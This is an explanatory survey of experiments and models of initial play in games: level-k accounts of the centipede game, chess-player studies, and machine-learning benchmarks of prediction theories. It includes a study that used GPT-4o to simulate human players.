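Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010), in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, tried to explain passing without assuming altruism or equilibrium. Their level-0 player picks a plan at random. In the four-move game, Ann's possible plans are taking at move 1, taking at move 3 and always passing. The higher levels then play as follows.

| Level | Ann | Bob |
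|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always passes | Takes at move 4 |
| 2 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 4 |
| 3 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 2 |
| 4 | Takes at move 1 | Takes at move 2 |

A level-1 Ann always passes, which looks generous, but she does it only to make more money. Against a random opponent, always passing earns her $2.47 on average, because one time in three he lets her have $6.40. We therefore can't tell from a person's choice whether she expects her opponent to be kind or careless.

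Kawagoe and Takizawa estimated that 48% of McKelvey and Palfrey's first-round players were at level 1, 23% at level 2, 30% at level 3 and none at level 4. The level-k model reproduces the first-round percentages almost exactly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model has four adjustable numbers (three shares and an error rate) to fit five percentages that must add up to 100. A close fit means more in longer games, which have more endings to predict. Level-k fitted better than quantal response equilibrium, with or without altruists, in six of the seven earlier data sets that Kawagoe and Takizawa examined.

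They also ran an experiment in Japan, in which 44 pairs played each six-move game once. When the total prize grew with each move, only one first mover took the larger share at once, and 57% of games ended at move 5. When the total was constant, 34% took at once and no game got past move 4. Backward induction predicts that the first mover takes at once in both games. Level-k predicts different play in the two games, because a player gains much less from meeting a careless opponent when the total is fixed. Level-k clearly fit best in the growing game, but it did no better than quantal response equilibrium with altruists in the constant one.

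Level-k predicts that stakes don't matter, because multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves all best replies unchanged. But when Amnon Rapoport and colleagues had groups of three play a nine-move game, six of 20 first movers ended the game immediately in the first round when the payoffs were in dollars and could reach thousands, compared with one of 20 when they were in cents.

The basic model also doesn't explain why games get shorter with practice. Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, let players revise their view of others between rounds. Each player starts with a weighted guess about the level that others use, then adds one count to a level each time she meets it. Suppose Ann first expects opponents to take at move 4, so she plans to take at move 3, and her guess counts as much as one observation. If every opponent she meets takes at move 2, then after six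 rounds she is indifferent between taking at move 3 and taking at move 1, and after a seventh she takes at move 1. This slow learning fits the gradual shift in the table of results. Ho and Su's model also fitted McKelvey and Palfrey's data significantly better than backward induction or an unchanging level-k model.

Ho and Su chose not to let players in their model learn within a game. If players did learn, a second player who expected a take and saw a pass would conclude that the first player reasoned less deeply than expected, and would pass more often. Ho and Su thought this contradicted the evidence, because people become more likely to take as the game goes on.

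The dynamic cognitive hierarchy, a model by Po-Hsuan Lin and Palfrey, does let players learn during a game. Level-0 players take or pass with equal probability at each move, and higher levels update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A level-2 Bob might start out thinking that Ann has a 40% chance of being level 0 and a 60% chance of being level 1, in which case she would be sure to pass. After she passes, he lowers the chance that she is level 0 to 25%. Her pass makes him think it more likely that she has reasoned about the game, whereas in the theorists' paradox a pass suggests that a player has reasoned too little.

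*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an unusual prediction of the model. Suppose players in a six-move game choose one of four plans in advance: taking at their first, second or third turn, or never. A player who picks a plan at random takes at the first turn a quarter of the time, while one who decides at random at each turn takes at that turn half the time. Everyone who reasons about random players should therefore pass for longer when choosing among plans. Standard game theory treats the two procedures as equivalent.

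Hu and colleagues had 192 people play six games under both procedures, and under a third in which players stated a choice for each of their turns. As the model predicts, games ended later when people picked one of the four plans, but the difference was small. They ended at move 4.00 on average, compared with 3.86 under each of the other procedures. The differences were no larger in the three games chosen because the model predicted a large effect there. Adding quantal responses to the model gave the best fit and accounted for this pattern. The evidence therefore supports a role for both limited reasoning and error, though the procedure had little effect on when games ended.

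### Chess players

These models assume that people find backward induction hard or doubt that others will follow it. Chess players practise looking ahead, so two groups of economists had them play the centipede game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, used a six-move version in which the first player could take $4 or pass, and the payoffs were $256 and $64 if both players passed every time. When chess players were matched with each other, 69% of first players took the $4 immediately, including every Grandmaster.

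*Field Centipedes* also reports a laboratory experiment in which chess players and students each played ten times. Students playing other students departed from the equilibrium as usual. When students played chess players, games ended at the first move ten times as often as when they played each other, according to the working paper version. The students had not become better at logic, but they apparently expected a chess player to take.

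Levitt and colleagues repeated the tournament part of the study as closely as they could at two American chess tournaments in 2008, and got nearly the opposite result. Only 3.9% of 102 first movers took at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters did. First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, while those who took earned $4. It is unclear why the results differ so much. Levitt and colleagues mention that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing draws or splitting prize money in advance. "But this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue," one Grandmaster said to explain his choice.

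They also had the same people play a game in which neither trust nor kindness matters. In the race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent must then bring it to between 91 and 99, and the player can reach 100 from any of those totals. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. In a version that allows numbers up to 10, the winning totals are 89, 78 and so on down to 1, so the first player can always win by starting with 1.

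In 57% of pairs, a player reached 10 and made no mistake afterwards. In the other version, the first player began with 1 and kept the advantage in only 13% of pairs. A player can win this race whatever she believes about her opponent, so the mistakes are failures of backward reasoning. They were common even among people whose work requires looking ahead.

But they don't explain the centipede game. Of the fifteen players who made no mistakes in either race, ten moved first in the centipede game, and none of them took at once. The fifteen took on 17% of their turns, less often than players who solved the races only in part. Early passing when the total grows is therefore better explained by doubt about the opponent, and that doubt was justified, since passing was profitable. Passing in the constant-sum game is harder to defend because it lost money on average, though a first mover who passed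 because they expected a careless opponent had misjudged people and did not necessarily reason badly.

The player who makes the last move doesn't have to predict what the opponent will do. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, 37% of the players who reached that move passed, giving up $64 so that the other player would get $256 instead of $32. Two of those who passed were among the fifteen who had played both races perfectly.

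## Thousands of games: what predicts first-time play

Economists study the centipede game and Goeree and Holt's pairs of games because equilibrium predicts play poorly in them, so the results show that equilibrium can fail but not how often. To measure how often, researchers need many games that nobody picked to make a point, and a way to score theories on all of them.

### Scoring a theory

People facing the same game rarely all make the same choice, so a useful theory should predict how many will make each one. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, score theories by likelihood, the probability a theory assigns to all the choices people actually made. Suppose 70 out of 100 people choose Top. Theories that assign Top a probability of 51%, 70% or 99% all correctly predict the most common choice, but the 70% theory has the highest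 likelihood.

A theory with adjustable parameters can look good on the data used to set them. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore fit each model to nine tenths of the games and score it on the rest, repeating this until every game has been in the test set. Testing on new games matters even for models with few parameters. A model's rank on the games used to fit it matched its rank on new games only 45% of the time, and one model fell from fifth to fourteenth.

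Likelihood doesn't show how much better a theory could have done. For this, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a measure called completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error).

If a naive guess has an average error of 10, the theory 7 and the best possible prediction 4, the theory's completeness is 50%, because it achieves half of the possible reduction in error. The lowest achievable error is usually above zero because people differ in ways that can't be predicted from the payoffs. Researchers estimate it from how people played each game, or by training a flexible algorithm on the same data.

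A theory that could fit anything would also have high completeness, which was Haile and colleagues' worry about quantal response equilibrium. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) therefore add a second measure, restrictiveness, which is how badly a theory fits artificially generated data. A good theory should fit real behaviour well but not the artificial data.

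### Ten experiments pooled

Wright and Leyton-Brown combined ten published experiments on two-player games, covering 142 games and 13,863 choices. The data include some of Goeree and Holt's pairs.

In 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose, which makes the likelihood of the data zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that each player chooses at random with some probability and otherwise plays the equilibrium. Where a game had several equilibria, they reported the average score and also the scores of the best and worst ones, picked with hindsight. The average equilibrium score was still worse than the score of every rival model on all but two of the ten datasets. The equilibrium model also fit best when well over half of its prediction came from random choice rather than equilibrium.

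One of the two exceptions came from senior students of finance and accounting. Equilibrium also did well on Goeree and Holt's "treasure" games, but only if we pick the best-fitting equilibrium after seeing the results. Several of those games have more than one equilibrium, so its average score was poor.

Among the competing models, quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection predicted better on about half of the datasets, and level-k and cognitive hierarchy predicted better on most of the others. If people both make mistakes that lose them little and take only a few steps of reasoning, a model that includes both should predict better than either kind. Stahl and Wilson's version of level-k, in which players at each level choose better options more often but not always, beat both kinds on the combined data and on most of the individual datasets.

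Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried 29 variants of that model. They recommend a cognitive hierarchy with noisy choices, which has two adjustable parameters, the average level τ and the precision λ. It predicted better than Stahl and Wilson's model, which has five. It made the choices in a test set about 10¹¹⁰ times as likely as random guessing did. A test set holds about 1,400 choices, so each choice was on average about 1.2 times as likely.

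The best estimate of τ was 1.12, which puts 33% of people at level 0, well above the 22% that Crawford considers far too high. In the cognitive hierarchy model without noise, level 0 is probably just absorbing ordinary errors. But the share stayed at about a third in models that allow for errors separately, and Burchardi and Penczynski found a similar share by reading players' messages. The high share could also mean that picking at random is a poor description of unstrategic players. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explored that possibility in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* and found that richer descriptions of level 0 improved the predictions significantly.

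### Learning from a theory's misses

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, used algorithms to find out what existing theories leave out. They set an easier task, predicting the most popular choice in games with three options per player. Random guessing gets this right a third of the time.

The analysis started with 86 games from six laboratory experiments. Level 1, the best reply to a random opponent, was right in 72% of them, so its completeness is (72 − 33)/(100 − 33), or 58%. Picking at random among the equilibrium choices was right in 42%. The algorithm was right in 77%. It uses a set of decision trees, each of which sorts games by a series of yes-or-no questions, and takes their most common prediction.

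Fudenberg and Liang then looked at the 14 games that the trees got right and level 1 got wrong. In one of them, a player's options pay the following amounts.

| | Opponent: first | Opponent: second | Opponent: third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47 | 51 | 28 | 42 |
| Second | 44 | 11 | 43 | 32.7 |
| Third | 43 | 91 | 11 | 48.3 |

Level 1 takes the third option, but more people took the first, whose payoffs are slightly lower on average and vary much less. The other 13 games had the same pattern. So Fudenberg and Liang raised every payoff to a power α below 1, which makes large payoffs count for less, as they would for someone who dislikes risk. With α at 0.4, the transformed payoffs average 4.43 for the first option and 4.40 for the third, so the order reverses. This change raised accuracy on the laboratory games to 79%, slightly above that of the trees. It doesn't fix every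 miss, including this one, because the order here reverses only when α is below about 0.46, and their estimate for these games was 0.625.

Experimenters had designed those 86 games to be interesting, so Fudenberg and Liang also drew 200 games with random payoffs and had people play them online. Level 1 did even better there, because random games tend to be simple. They then trained an algorithm to predict how often people choose the level-1 option, and kept drawing games until they had 200 in which it predicted that fewer than half would choose it. The table shows how often, in percent, each rule predicted the most popular choice.

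| Rule | Laboratory (86) | Random (200) | Designed to defeat level 1 (200) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium choice | 42 | 57 | 43 | 49 |
| Level 1 | 72 | 87 | 36 | 63 |
| Level 1 with risk aversion | 79 | 92 | 41 | 68 |
| Decision trees | 77 | 86 | 73 | 74 |

The differences come mostly from the games rather than the players. When Fudenberg and Liang gave the laboratory games to online participants, level 1 predicted correctly in 68% of the games, close to the 72% for the original participants.

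In the designed games, a simple rule was right about 65% of the time: if one equilibrium is better for both players than all the others, predict that one. In one of these games, two players who both choose the first option get 90 each, while the other two equilibria give both players 55 or both players 70. Against a random opponent, the first option averages 55 and the second 57.3, so level 1 picks the second and misses the equilibrium that is best for both players. But the rule of predicting the better equilibrium was right in only 38% of the laboratory games, barely better than guessing.

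Of all 486 games, only the equilibrium rule was right in 115, only level 1 with risk aversion was right in 175, and both were right in 155, so at least one was right in 92% of games. It is hard to know which rule to trust in a given game, so Fudenberg and Liang trained another set of trees to choose between them from features of the game. This combination was right in 79% of games.

This suggests that equilibrium predicts first-time play well where it coincides with an obviously attractive outcome. A player who scans the payoff table for an outcome that is good for both players will find the same cell, so these successful predictions don't show that people reason their way to equilibrium. They also don't support payoff dominance as a general principle, because players often choose a safer option over the best shared outcome.

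### Why some games are harder

In a much larger study, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 1,208 games of the simplest kind, with two options per player. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 Americans, who each played 20 games, in either role, with a new partner every time and no feedback. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 cents, and each person was paid for one game. They excluded games without an equilibrium in pure strategies, such as matching pennies.

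Their benchmark was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. It was given only a game's eight payoffs and learned to predict how many people choose each row. They scored other models by how much of the network's improvement over random guessing each one achieved.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
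| Level 2 with noise, beliefs about others' noise and risk aversion | 86% |
| The same, with a network setting both kinds of noise for each game | 96% |
| The same, with a network also setting the mix of levels | 97% |

Equilibrium can correctly predict which option most people choose and still have a larger error than random guessing. If 70% of people choose the equilibrium option, equilibrium predicts 100% and is off by 30 points, whereas a guess of 50% is off by 20. In Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint, equilibrium's average squared error was 0.1625, nearly double the 0.0875 of random guessing. They based equilibrium's completeness only on a second measure, which reflects how well predictions rise and fall with the real shares. Based on squared error alone, its completeness would have been about −94%.

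The preprint also compared level 2, level 3 and quantal response equilibrium, each with risk aversion and beliefs about others' noise. All three scored 86% or 86.5%. In games this small, a model that stops after two steps of reasoning predicts about as well as one that assumes a noisy equilibrium. It matters more that the model allows for people choosing imperfectly, expecting others to do so and disliking risk.

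The largest gain after that came from letting noise differ between games. In some games nearly everyone finds the better option, and in others people choose almost as if the payoffs were equal. Zhu and colleagues call the second kind complex and looked for features of the payoff table associated with it. Noise was lower when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. It was higher when reaching equilibrium took more steps, when payoffs were large or varied a lot, and when the players' highest payoffs were far apart.

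Choices were also noisier when the trade-off between rows was hard to weigh. In one game, the first row pays 17 or 30 and the second pays 34 or 15, depending on the opponent's choice. The second row pays 17 more in one column and 15 less in the other, so its average is only 1 higher. A player has to weigh these two large, opposite differences to see which row is better. The comparison would be simple if one row paid more in both columns.

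To check that their index of these features measures difficulty, they had 1,008 new people play 500 new games. People took longer over games that scored as more complex and were less sure they had chosen well, though the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). The index accounts for only a third of the differences in noise between games, so much of what makes a game hard remains unexplained.

Letting the network change people's levels from game to game added only one point. This suggests another possible explanation for Georganas, Healy and Weber's finding that a person's level in one family of games doesn't predict their level in another. People may take about the same number of steps in every game but make more mistakes in harder ones, which would look like a change of level. The evidence for this is limited because players at different levels often choose the same row when each player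 has only two options, and because Zhu and colleagues modelled the average person, not individuals.

### Evolved rules and simulated players

Another approach is to test which rules for playing unfamiliar games do well in competition. In 2003, Selten and colleagues reported a contest in which economics students wrote programs to play any game with three options per player. In each round the programs played 500,000 random games, and the students used the results to improve their programs. The programs played pure equilibria increasingly often, and when a game had several, they favoured the one with the highest joint payoff. When a game had no pure equilibrium, most programs followed a chain of best replies much like level-k.

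Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2019), in *Evolutionary stable solution concepts for initial play*, automated this. Each simulated player has two small programs. One rates how good a reply one strategy is to another, and the other uses these ratings to judge pairs of strategies. The players meet at random in games that never repeat. Over thousands of rounds, altered copies of good performers replace poor performers until the population's average behaviour stops changing. Players may hold wrong expectations because they cannot correct them within a game.

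The evolved rule picks what Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé call the "right" solution to the traveler's dilemma. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Backward induction gives the second player almost nothing, but the evolved rule gives that player 40%. This fits the idea that people bring rules of thumb from many past situations to a new game. But the rules evolved to earn money in random games, so they are evidence about human play only to the extent that they match what people do.

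Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, simulated players with the language model GPT-4o. They wrote instructions describing different depths of reasoning and found the mixture that best matched Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 data. In four new games with ranges of 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, this mixture had 53% to 73% less prediction error than GPT-4o without instructions. Manning and Horton also tried instructions unrelated to strategy, such as playing as a historical figure or having a certain personality type. Some of these matched one version of the game but failed on others.

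They then defined 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the bonus and how players earn money. Some were cooperative, some were pure conflict and many had a dominant strategy. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the simulated players gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as the uninstructed model did, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium. Equilibrium was therefore the strongest of the three benchmarks here, though it did badly in most of the other studies. With only three people per game, we can learn little about any single game, but we can draw conclusions about the whole collection because the games were chosen at random.

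These simulations are useful for predicting play, and they show that a description of reasoning fitted to one game can carry over to games with quite different payoffs. They don't show how people reason. GPT-4o may draw on accounts of human behaviour from its training, and telling it to reason two steps ahead doesn't mean that the people it imitates do so.

### Equilibrium as a long-run idea

Defenders of equilibrium can accept all these scores and reply that equilibrium was never meant to describe first-time play. If players reach equilibrium through experience, as in Nash's mass-action interpretation, then 22% completeness in games they have never seen is unsurprising.

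That reply leaves out Nash's other interpretation, in which rational players meet once. Economists also apply equilibrium well beyond the cases that learning would justify. Crawford thinks that in few applications have players faced earlier situations as similar as learning models assume. He suspects that researchers use equilibrium anyway because they hope it is right on average, or fear they would have no basis for analysis without it.

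It is unclear how closely a precedent must resemble the game being played. The students in Selten's contest never prepared their programs for a particular game, yet the programs moved towards equilibrium, so general experience with games may be enough for some purposes. Even repeating the same game isn't always enough, since claims in the traveler's dilemma moved away from equilibrium when the penalty was small. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that equilibrium may have a larger role in repeated play, but they also cite an experiment by Seth Frey and Robert Goldstone in which repeated play did not converge.
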